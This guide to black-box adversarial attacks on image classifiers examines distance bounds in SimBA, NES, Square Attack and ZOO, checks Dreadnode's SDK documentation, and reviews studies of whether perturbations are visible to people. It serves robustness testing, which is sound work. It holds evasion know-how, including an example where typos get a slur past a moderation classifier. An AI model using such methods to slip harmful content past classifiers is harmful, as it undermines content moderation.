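With a step size of 0.05, 500 accepted steps give an L2 distance of at most 1.12, since clipping pixel values to the valid range can only reduce the distance. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same distance, but the attack needs more queries.

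Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2 and up to 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks, which limits the distance to 20. The average distance was only 3.98, equivalent to about 400 accepted steps, because most runs ended much earlier.

In the one-value-at-a-time version, L-infinity reaches 0.2, or 51 levels, with the first accepted step and stays there. A limit on L-infinity would either block every full step or never take effect.

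Guo and colleagues also tried smooth, low-frequency waves across the whole picture as directions. These are orthonormal too, so the L2 bound still holds, but each step changes nearly every pixel. For 98% of these directions, either adding or subtracting the step lowered the confidence in the correct label, compared with 73% for single colour values. The average distance fell to 3.06. However, with this restricted set of waves, about 2.5% of the targeted attacks still failed after 60,000 queries.

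#### Does the bound hold in Dreadnode's version?

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) restates the bound and also requires the directions to be orthonormal. The API reference for Dreadnode's `SimBASampler` describes "random noise masks" and doesn't mention orthonormality, so the bound may not hold for that sampler.

How badly the formula could fail depends on whether the software scales each mask to length 1 and whether the sampler reuses masks, neither of which the reference specifies. If the masks are scaled, random masks on a large picture are almost at right angles to each other, and 500 different masks at a step size of 0.05 would give a distance of about 1.12. But the default settings are 500 masks and 10,000 iterations, so if the sampler reuses the masks and accepts each one 20 times in the same direction, the distance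 before clipping is about 22, while the formula for 10,000 orthonormal steps gives 5. If the masks aren't scaled, a single step could exceed 1.12, as in the example of random shifts in the previous section.

Dreadnode also has a newer function, `simba_evasion`, which changes one coordinate at a time. The bound still holds if the function never changes the same coordinate twice. An 8 × 8 digit has 64 coordinates, so with a step size of 0.05 and no reuse, the L2 distance could not exceed 0.4. A larger distance in the log would mean that the function reuses coordinates or takes larger steps.

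The same check works for any version. If the squared L2 distance divided by $s^2$ is clearly higher than the number of accepted steps, the bound doesn't hold. After 100 accepted steps of 0.05, for example, the L2 distance should be 0.5 or slightly less.

#### Does SimBA need confidence values?

Dreadnode's documentation is inconsistent about whether SimBA needs confidence values. The image tutorial says that it does and that it won't work on a target that returns only labels. Further down the same page, however, the example of the ready-made `simba_attack` supplies only a yes-or-no function, and a comparison table lists a yes-or-no signal as the only requirement.

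The published algorithm needs confidence values. With a yes-or-no score, the original and almost every picture near it score 0, so the scores can't be used to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. The search would succeed only if a single step happened to change the label. Testers who have confidence values should use `simba_search` or `SimBASampler` with a confidence scorer, and those who have only labels should use HopSkipJump.

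### NES, Square Attack and ZOO

*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) estimate a gradient from confidence values. The attack changes the picture slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then compares the target's confidence for the two versions. Averaging the results over many random directions gives an estimate of how to change each pixel.

In 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues combined these estimates with *projection*, which moves the candidate back to the nearest picture within the budget after each step. For example, under an L-infinity budget of 0.15, projection clips the first section's perturbation of (0, 0.1, 0, −0.2) to (0, 0.1, 0, −0.15). Under an L2 budget of 0.112, it halves every difference, because the perturbation's L2 distance is about 0.224, twice the budget. Projection lets the attack raise the confidence in the wrong label as far as possible without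 going over budget.

*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020), uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It changes the values in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the target's confidence moves the right way. In the L-infinity version, each new square shifts values up or down by the full budget. The L-infinity distance therefore stays at the budget for almost the whole run, and minimising it would work against the attack.

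Both attacks use the fixed-budget form. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines score-based attacks in the same way, with one budget for the perturbation and another for the number of queries. An attack fails if it uses up its queries without changing the label.

*Zeroth-order optimisation* (ZOO), which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published in 2017, applies Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum without access to the model's internals. It estimates the gradient for one pixel value at a time by querying the model with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered. Computing the distance term requires no queries, but the term still influences how the search changes the image.

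#### A missing limit

Dreadnode's API reference lists no budget or norm for its NES and ZOO samplers and doesn't mention projection or a distance term. Both samplers use Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into steps. Adam's first step moves each value by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With the NES sampler's default learning rate of 0.01, the first step on a 224 × 224 colour picture gives an L2 distance of about 3.9. The tutorial's learning rate of 0.1 gives about 39 before clipping, which is more than the Boundary Attack's median distance after 1,000 queries.

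The `within_budget` constraint from the previous section doesn't fix this, because it can discard an over-budget candidate but doesn't move the search back. The sampler may then test more pictures around the rejected one that are all over budget too, and receive no scores. A smaller learning rate only delays the problem. Testers who need a firm limit can choose an attack that has one built in, or add projection to the sampler's code.

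Once an attack has succeeded, a binary search between the adversarial example and the original can often reduce the distance with few queries. Dreadnode's `BoundarySampler` does this in about 14 queries at its default precision. Despite its name, it is not the Boundary Attack. The reduction is likely to be largest after NES or Square Attack, which can go well past the decision boundary, and small after SimBA, which stops just beyond it.

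### What an extra distance objective changes

Dreadnode explains that in its SDK, the *study* runs the search and holds the objective and stopping conditions, while the *sampler* proposes candidates. A distance objective can affect which trial the study ranks as best, but it affects the sampler's proposals only if the sampler reads it.

Each image sampler for these attacks has an `objective` setting that specifies which score to use. If SimBA or NES uses the confidence score, the distance is logged but doesn't affect the search. The logged distance doesn't affect HopSkipJump either if it uses the score for a changed label, because its sampler measures distance itself, using its own copy of the original and its own `norm` setting.

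By default, `objective` is empty, and the reference doesn't specify which score the sampler uses in that case. If it uses a merged score that subtracts the distance, SimBA might never move away from the original. With a step size of 0.05 and equal weights, the first step would improve the merged score only if it raised the wrong label's confidence by more than 0.05, and few single-pixel changes do that. The 101st accepted step would need a gain of only 0.0025, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

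Merging the distance with the yes-or-no score could make HopSkipJump misjudge whether an attack succeeded, as it could in the report code from the previous section. The sampler's default threshold for success is 0, so a large distance could turn a success into a failure if it counts as negative, or a failure into a success if the scores are simply averaged. The tutorial avoids both errors by specifying the yes-or-no score, although it calls the setting `adversarial_objective` and the API reference calls it `objective`.

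To check whether the distance objective steers the search, a tester can run the attack twice with the same random seed, once with the objective and once without. If the target always returns the same output for the same image and the two runs generate identical candidates, the objective affects only the log and the ranking.

The choice of distance and stopping rule should also match the algorithm:

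| Algorithm | Distance to log | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | The one selected in `norm` | At a fixed number of queries, or when the distance stops falling |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | As for HopSkipJump |
| SimBA | L2, and L0 if each step changes one value | At the first wrong label |
| NES with projection | The one that the projection limits | At the first wrong label |
| Square Attack | The one that its budget limits, usually L-infinity | At the first wrong label |
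| ZOO | L2 | At a fixed number of queries, since it can still reduce the distance after a success |

If the search minimises one distance and the log records another, the result is the same error as the Foolbox fault described earlier. HopSkipJump has separate update rules for L2 and L-infinity. The original Boundary Attack was designed for L2 alone, and it did poorly when Chen and colleagues measured L-infinity. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, its median untargeted L-infinity distance was 0.030, compared with 0.007 for HopSkipJump.

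### Comparing attacks that treat distance differently

Guo and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 by average number of queries, average L2 distance and success rate. Their "QL-attack" is the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Attack | Queries | L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| NES attack | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| SimBA, single values | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |

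The Boundary Attack's 100% success rate is automatic, because the attack starts from a wrongly labelled picture. Its query count is also hard to interpret, because a search that keeps reducing the distance has no natural stopping point. Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 2.71 for the same attack after 20,000 queries, which is less than half the distance Guo and colleagues reported, in about a sixth of the queries. The two papers used different pictures, and Guo and colleagues took their Boundary Attack figures from other researchers' work. Ranking the two papers' results together would therefore be misleading.

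Comparing attacks is fairer when they share a distance limit. Guo and colleagues used one when they tested SimBA and a low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They counted the Boundary Attack as successful only if its adversarial image was at least as close to the original as the most distant one from SimBA's successful runs. With up to 5,000 queries for each of 50 images, SimBA succeeded on 70% and the Boundary Attack on 25%.

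In more recent work, attacks with access to confidence values still need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against these score-based attacks, reports that the strongest of them need dozens of queries, compared with thousands for decision-based attacks. ZOO is an exception, and Dreadnode warns that it may need thousands of queries even for a 64-value picture. For images, Dreadnode recommends HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack or Square Attack.

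Some newer attacks have no pixel budget. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. It compares the finished picture with the original using image-quality measures. In a toy example with three classes, NES fooled the classifier in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the picture back towards its original class. Searching over the class signal that guides the diffusion model succeeded in 49% of runs with the same number of queries per step. The toy example doesn't measure how the two methods perform on real photographs.

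### The distance curve of a single run

Plotting distance against the number of queries shows how a run developed, and Dreadnode includes this curve with each evasion finding. The expected shape depends on the algorithm. For SimBA, the distance should rise with the square root of the number of accepted steps until the label changes. For Square Attack, the L-infinity distance should stay close to the perturbation budget. A falling curve indicates progress only for attacks that minimise distance.

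The raw curve for HopSkipJump goes up and down because the log includes the outward steps and the midpoints of the binary search. In the two-value example, the distance goes from 5 to 8.9 before dropping to 3.35. Some midpoints are also closer to the original than any successful candidate, but the classifier labels them correctly. This is another reason to plot the smallest distance among the wrongly labelled candidates so far. That line starts at the first success and never rises.

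If the distance is still falling when the queries run out, the final distance depends mostly on the query limit. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, although it levelled off sooner on handwritten digits. Stopping at a preset distance, such as 0.05, shows only that the model fails at that distance, not how much smaller the change could have been.

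A flat line may mean that the search is stuck. Chen and colleagues suggest that this can happen in targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary picture of the target class. A simple test is to run the attack again from another picture of that class. If the first run levels off at a distance of 11 and the second reaches 6, the first result depended on its starting picture, and 6 is the better upper bound on the smallest distance.

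If a target's answers vary randomly, a single lucky answer can permanently lower the smallest-distance line. The tester should therefore also send the closest candidate several more times and record how often the label is wrong. Randomness also made the binary search unstable when Chen and colleagues tested a defence that classifies many randomly shifted copies of each picture and takes a majority vote. Near the boundary the vote could go either way, so they had to make the search coarser.

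## Checking whether a small distance is invisible to people

A finished search gives the tester the closest candidate it found that fools the classifier. Dreadnode's evasion guide claims that a tiny distance makes the altered input "indistinguishable from the original". This is true if no pixel value changes by enough to survive rounding, because the two saved files are then identical. Most published attacks make larger changes, and only people can determine whether those are visible.

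Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Some pairs look alike even though the distance between them is large, and others look different even though it is small.

When a small distance isn't necessary for a change to go unnoticed, a distance budget excludes altered pictures that would have fooled both the classifier and the people watching it. When a small distance isn't sufficient, the tester's results include attacks that anyone would have spotted, or pictures that the classifier got right because their correct label had changed.

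### Large distances that people overlook

Slight rotations and shifts are the standard example of changes that produce a large distance but leave a picture looking much the same. Sharif and colleagues show two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a classifier labelled "cat" and "truck" after such a change. Both still look much like the originals, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 on the 0–1 scale, an RMS change of about 73 levels out of 255.

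Pixel distances compare values at the same position, so they are very sensitive to movement. Shifting a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range, although the pattern looks the same.

A large change can also go unnoticed if it covers very little of the picture. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let people increase the change in the red value of a single pixel. Many gave up without seeing any difference at a change of 128 levels, which is an L-infinity distance of 0.5, or 16 times the common budget of 8/255.

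A large change in colour can be much harder to spot than noise at a similar distance from the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) used a forced-choice study to measure how often people preferred the altered picture to the original, where 0.5 means no preference. For noise from BIM, which repeats the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps, the rate fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the average L-infinity distance rose to about 0.35. Attacks that changed colours or textures also reached large L-infinity distances, but their rates stayed between 0.406 and 0.476.

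### When people start to notice

Sen and colleagues measured the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change that a person can detect. They took 299 × 299 pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat and altered each in ten ways. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different. They could go back to see the original. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed the attention checks.

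If people judged pictures by L2 distance, they would stop at the same L2 distance for every kind of change. They did not, and the other distances did no better:

| Picture and distance | First kind of change | Median when noticed | Second kind of change | Median when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, L1 | Single-step attack | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| Macaw, L2 | Noise from a multi-step gradient attack | 1,049 | Every value, by the same amount | 4,402 |
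| Cat, L-infinity | 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 | 101 × 101 square | 12 |

These figures are in levels, so the macaw's 1,049 is an L2 distance of 4.1 on the 0–1 scale, or an RMS change of 2 levels. The koala from the section on computing the distance had a larger RMS change, 2.6 levels. The pictures and attacks differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they make it risky to assume that nobody could see the koala's perturbation.

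Another comparison rules out every pixel norm at once, including those that nobody has tried. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, all by the same number of levels, $a$. For any $p$ above zero, the distance is then

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = a \cdot 288^{1/p}$$

Two such changes with the same $a$ have the same distance, wherever the 288 values are. But the median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. The formula doesn't include position, so no choice of $p$ can account for this difference.

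Colour and edges also mattered. In the panda image, people noticed scattered changes at 57.5 levels when only red values changed, but at 31 when the same number of changed values made up whole pixels. They noticed a change to a large central square at 6 levels and a change to the entire picture at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's border made it easier to notice.

The study used only three photographs, and its participants could return to the original, which real viewers often can't do. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably need a larger change before becoming suspicious. The study's thresholds therefore apply to careful comparison, which is the situation that "indistinguishable from the original" describes.

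### Small changes that alter the correct label

Visible noise may not matter to the attacker, but an adversarial example is invalid if the alteration changes how people label the picture. Sharif and colleagues tested whether this happens in three online studies with 399 participants, one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant sorted 25 pictures into ten categories. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead people as well as the classifier. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so nobody could label an altered picture by remembering the original.

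In the L0 study, the pictures made to mislead people differed from the original handwritten digits in about 4% of their pixels (about 31 of 784). People labelled these pictures correctly only 3% of the time. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so people must usually have read a different digit. A few dozen changed pixels were enough to change the digit people saw, although Dreadnode presents the number of changed values as a sign of how "surgical" an attack was.

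Sharif and colleagues caution that this does not mean earlier adversarial examples were visible. The study shows what the budget permits, but ordinary attacks don't try to mislead people and may produce harmless-looking pictures well inside it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) automated the search for such pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program searched pictures of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly to line them up with the original, and chose the closest. It then changed the original to look more like that picture, staying within the distance limit. They also altered some digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

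Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on the same new digit:

| Limit | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, mean of 25.9 pixels for the successes | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the 100 unmodified digits changed label. The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the automated search missed many label-changing pictures within the larger budget, so a low rate from a program doesn't guarantee that a budget is safe.

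These pictures also undermined a formal guarantee for one defence, which was proven to label at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was valid, but it covered agreement with the labels the digits had before they were altered. An attack test that relies on the old labels has the same weakness, as the cat and apple examples showed.

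Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are common only for handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white. In photographs, an object can be small enough that replacing it changes the image by only a small distance. Tramèr and colleagues covered a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, then added random noise to the original photograph at the same L2 distance. The goldfinch was still there in the noisy version, and they describe the noise as imperceptible.

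#### Does it happen within the standard budget for photographs?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories. They trained a classifier to resist attacks, then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against it at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The classifier got 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked pictures right, which left 2,629 apparent successes.

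Three people labelled those 2,629 pictures, first in the attacked version and then in the clean one. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues also had GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, label the pictures. They judged a picture *valid* if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid.

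More than a quarter of the recorded successes were therefore doubtful. Excluding the invalid pictures lowers the attack's success rate from 26.3% to 20.5% (1,902 of 9,273). For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong category as the classifier, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of that category.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked pictures at 90.46%. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the classifier got right, which nobody checked. Average accuracy on the pictures that people did label was about 64%. The three raters were also members of the research team, so establishing the exact numbers would require a larger and more independent sample.

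The result may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. An attack on a fragile model can succeed with noise that is meaningless to people, whereas a well-defended model may change its prediction only when the picture begins to resemble something else. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which pictures made to attack a network trained for robustness fooled people more easily. Checking labels is therefore more important when the classifier is harder to attack.

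### SSIM, colour distance and LPIPS

Pixel norms ignore position, pattern and colour, so researchers have proposed measures that follow human judgement more closely. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) called for a measure that could replace the norms in both making and assessing adversarial examples. The main candidates compare the original and adversarial images by their local structure, their colour, or the internal responses they produce in a neural network.

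**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures $x$ and $y$ in three respects. Clements and Lao (2022), in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, give the parts as luminance, contrast and structure:

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + \eta}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + \eta}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + \eta}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \eta}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + \eta}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + \eta}$$

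Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two pictures get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. In the simplest version, SSIM is the product $l \cdot c \cdot s$, which equals 1 when the pictures are identical.

The four-pixel original (50, 120, 120, 230) shows how this differs from L2. The candidate from the earlier section is (50, 150, 120, 190). A second candidate, (75, 145, 145, 255), is the original with every pixel 25 levels brighter. Leaving out the small constants gives:

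| Candidate | L2, in levels | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels changed | 50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| All pixels brighter | 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both pictures are the same L2 distance from the original, but SSIM scores the brighter one as closer because its pattern of light and dark is intact. For a full-size picture, the software repeats the SSIM calculation in a small window that moves across the picture, and usually averages the results. Sen and colleagues used windows 7 pixels wide.

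SSIM measures similarity, so a higher value means a smaller change. A tester who wants a distance to minimise can use $1 - \text{SSIM}$.

**Perceptual colour distance** estimates how different two colours look to people, since equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. The software converts each pixel to a colour space built around human vision, such as CIELAB, which has one value for lightness, one for green to red and one for blue to yellow. In the simplest version, the colour distance of a pixel is the L2 distance between its old and new CIELAB values. Later formulas add corrections for colours where this distance poorly matches the difference people see.

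Suppose a mid-grey pixel has the value 128 in all three channels. Raising only its green value by 40 gives a CIELAB distance of about 29, while raising only its blue value by 40 gives about 23, even though the pixel distance is 40 in both cases. The two changes differ far more in lightness, which rises by 11.5 units for green and 1.3 for blue. Clements and Lao list an attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) that uses a perceptual colour distance, and note that such methods don't guarantee any limit on the pixel distance.

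**LPIPS**, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both pictures through a neural network trained to classify images and compares what happens inside it. Despite the name, it is a distance, so lower means more alike. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation:

1. Run each picture through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
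2. Scale every list to length 1, so that only the proportions between its numbers count.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list, $\phi(x)$, and take the L2 distance between the lists for the two pictures:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

For example, suppose a layer has a single position with two numbers. If the original produces (3, 4) and the candidate produces (4, 3), scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is 0.28. If the candidate produces (6, 8) instead, scaling turns it into (0.6, 0.8), the same as the original, so the distance is zero.

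The original LPIPS also weights the numbers to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. A logged LPIPS value therefore needs the network's name and a note on whether the software used the weights.

### How closely these measures follow people

Clements and Lao had 86 people rate the quality of adversarial images from 1 (best) to 5. They compared projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard multi-step gradient attack, with three attacks of their own that steer changes away from sensitive parts of the picture. The table shows their results for ImageNet photographs, with RMS as a share of the range.

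| Attack | RMS change | SSIM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.072 | 0.958 | 2.24 |
| Steered by pixel clusters | 0.061 | 0.969 | 1.94 |
| Steered by local variance | 0.055 | 0.975 | 1.58 |
| Steered by SSIM | 0.069 | 0.961 | 1.67 |

PGD is worst on all three measures and the variance method is best, so the scores contain some information. But people preferred the SSIM-steered pictures to the cluster-steered ones, even though the cluster-steered ones scored better on both RMS and SSIM.

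A threshold doesn't transfer between datasets either. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier trained to resist attacks, the variance method reached an SSIM of 0.980 and an RMS change of 0.014, both better than anything in the table. But people gave those pictures an average rating of 2.90, which was worse than the rating for any attack on ImageNet.

Sen and colleagues also tested distance measures on their just-noticeable pictures. A perfect measure would give all of them the same value, but $1 - \text{SSIM}$ and a distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3 did not. The pixel norm with $p = 3$, which weights large differences more heavily than L2, came closest, though its values still varied a lot.

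Results for LPIPS look much better. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit Jordan and colleagues (2019) with first using it to quantify adversarial distortions, tested it against human judgement. Participants saw an original and an altered version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and then answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. When the two pictures were identical, people said "different" only 4.1% of the time.

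An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. LPIPS did better than L2 even with an untrained, randomly initialized network.

Sen and colleagues found that network features fit human judgement poorly, while Laidlaw and colleagues found that they fit well, but the two studies measured different things. Sen and colleagues used a single layer without the scaling steps, and compared adversarial noise with coloured dots and rectangles. Laidlaw and colleagues used scaled outputs from several layers and compared only adversarial attacks.

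The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, so it supports using LPIPS to judge whether one attack is generally more visible than another. The study provides much weaker evidence about whether people will notice the change to a particular picture at a given LPIPS distance, because it collected about five answers per pair and individual pictures can differ widely from their group's average.

### When the search exploits the measure

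A measure that works on ordinary pictures may fail when a search minimises it, because a score can be low either when a change is hard to see or when the measure misses a visible change. LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, the kind of system that adversarial examples fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looks for imperceptible changes that can change which pictures such a metric rates as similar.

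With Inception v3, people first noticed PGD noise on the macaw at a median feature distance of 13.6, but they noticed scattered red dots at 1.8. If a tester set the limit at 13.6 based on experiments with PGD, a search could add dots far past the point where people see them.

Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that work within an LPIPS limit. One of them, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, resembles Carlini and Wagner's method. It maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty, which is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit. In the human study, their two LPIPS-based attacks were the strongest at a given level of visibility. Optimising LPIPS can therefore produce attacks that are hard to see, and doing so does not necessarily make LPIPS a bad measure of visibility. This conclusion depends on the participants' answers, which the attacks did not use in their search.

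Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish *self-bounded* attacks, where the network under attack also computes the LPIPS distance, from *externally bounded* attacks, where a separate network computes it. For an independent check, the tester should use a separate network, because one weakness in a shared network could affect both the wrong label and the visibility score.

Better metrics will not remove the need to check labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always puts pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different ones is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so there would be no errors left to test for.

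### A check that a small team can run

The tester can use the numbers to choose which pictures need attention and then put the pictures in front of people.

1. Log L2 and L-infinity for the saved file, with the scale and the image size.
2. Add one perceptual measure that the search did not optimise. If the search used only pixel distances, LPIPS from a network other than the target is a reasonable choice.
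3. Sort the successful candidates by each measure, and look at the highest-ranking ones first. A picture with a low L2 distance but an unusually high LPIPS distance deserves a closer look.
4. View each saved file at the size at which people would normally see it. Magnifying the difference tenfold helps to find out what the attack did, but has no bearing on whether anyone would notice.
5. Ask people who have not seen the originals what each candidate shows.
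6. Ask other people to tell the candidates from the originals.

Dreadnode's image findings show the original and the adversarial picture side by side, which covers part of step 4. But the person who ran the attack is a poor judge of whether the change is visible, because they know where to look.

Step 5 tests whether the label has changed. The design of Sharif and colleagues suits this test, with one group of people labeling the candidates and another labeling the originals. The second group is needed because people may also misread some originals. The tester can use the 70% rule from Tramèr and colleagues. With ten viewers per picture, a candidate keeps its label if at least seven give the original one. The tester should not count candidates that fail as successful attacks or include their distances in the average.

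Step 6 tests whether people notice the change. In a *forced-choice* test, the viewer sees the original and the candidate in random order and must choose which one has been altered, even when unsure. Someone who can't see a difference will be right half the time. This makes the results easier to interpret than answers to "Can you see a change?", which depend on how willing people are to say yes.

#### How many correct answers exceed chance?

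Suppose 50 different pairs get one answer each. Pure guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 3.5. The probability of at least $k$ correct answers by guessing is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^{50}} \sum_{i=k}^{50} \binom{50}{i}$$

For 31 correct answers this is 6.0%, and for 32 it is 3.2%. With the usual 5% limit, 32 or more correct answers out of 50 are evidence that people can see at least some of the changes. The same calculation in Python is:

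```python
from math import comb

n, correct = 50, 32
p = sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(correct, n + 1)) / 2**n   # about 0.032
```

People may score below 32 even if they can see some of the changes. If they detect a share $d$ of the changes and guess on the rest, they will be right on $d + (1-d)/2$ of the pairs on average. Detecting one change in five gives 60%, or 30 correct answers out of 50. They would then reach 32 only about a third of the time, so a test of this size would usually miss that some changes are visible.

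The tester should therefore also calculate how many of the changes could be visible despite the result. The last column shows the largest share of visible changes compatible with a score of exactly half, at 95% confidence.

| Pairs | Correct answers that exceed chance | Share people might still detect after a score of half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 25% |
| 100 | 59 | 17% |
| 200 | 113 | 12% |
| 400 | 217 | 8% |

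Fifty answers are enough to show that people can easily see an attack's changes. The tester needs several hundred to support a claim that fewer than one change in ten is visible.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. One person who judges the same pair 50 times gives far less information than 50 people who each judge it once, because once that person finds a telltale spot, they will be right every time. Spreading the answers over many pictures and several viewers reduces this problem.

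The total can also hide a few obvious failures. If five of the 50 changes are plain to everyone and the other 45 are invisible, the expected score is only 27.5. To catch the obvious ones, the tester can show each pair to ten people and flag every picture that nine or ten get right. If viewers are only guessing, a picture has about a 1% chance of being flagged, so the tester should expect about one false alarm in every two runs of 50 pictures. The tester can repeat the test on the flagged pictures with new viewers.

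People find changes more easily when they can look for longer or switch back and forth between the two pictures. Small screens hide detail, so Sen and colleagues let no one take part on a mobile phone. They also dropped 26 of their 68 participants for failing attention checks, so a tester who works online should recruit more people than the calculation requires.

If viewers answer "same" or "different" instead, the test needs some identical pairs to measure false alarms. Suppose people call 30% of the altered pairs different, but also 4% of the identical ones. The estimated share of changes they really detected is then (0.30 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or 27%.

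The test should match the viewing conditions in the threat model. A moderator who checks uploaded photographs never sees the originals, so a side-by-side test would be too strict. A fairer test mixes the adversarial images with unaltered pictures and asks viewers which ones look tampered with. An attack can fail the side-by-side test and pass this one, so the tester needs to record which test the viewers took.

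## Text, tables and attackers who need not hide

A photograph can change slightly at every pixel and still look the same, but a reader who compares two versions of a text can always find the letter or word that differs. In a table of bank transactions, even a large change may go unnoticed because nobody reads the table. The tester therefore has to decide what a distance should represent before choosing a formula.

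### Measuring a change in text

*Edit distance* usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counting the words that differ is coarser and corresponds to L0 for images. A third measure, *semantic similarity*, estimates how close two texts are in meaning.

Suppose the original is a line from a film review, "I would not watch it again".

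| Candidate | Edit distance | Words changed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not wacth it again | 2 | 1 | Same |
| I would not see it again | 5 | 1 | Same |
| I would now watch it again | 1 | 1 | Reversed |

Only the candidate with the smallest edit distance reverses the meaning, so a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, should change its answer. If the expected label is still "negative", the test would count the correct answer as a successful attack, the same mistake as with the cat and the apple.

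Edit distance is a good measure for attacks that rely on misspellings. In one of Dreadnode's examples, three typos in a slur get a comment past a moderation classifier. People can still read the slur, so the correct label hasn't changed. For text, the "Score" column in the findings table counts changed *tokens*, the words or word fragments that software splits text into. So a score of 3 could mean three changed tokens in a review or an L2 distance of 3 in a picture of a digit.

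To compare meanings, software runs each text through a *sentence encoder*, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

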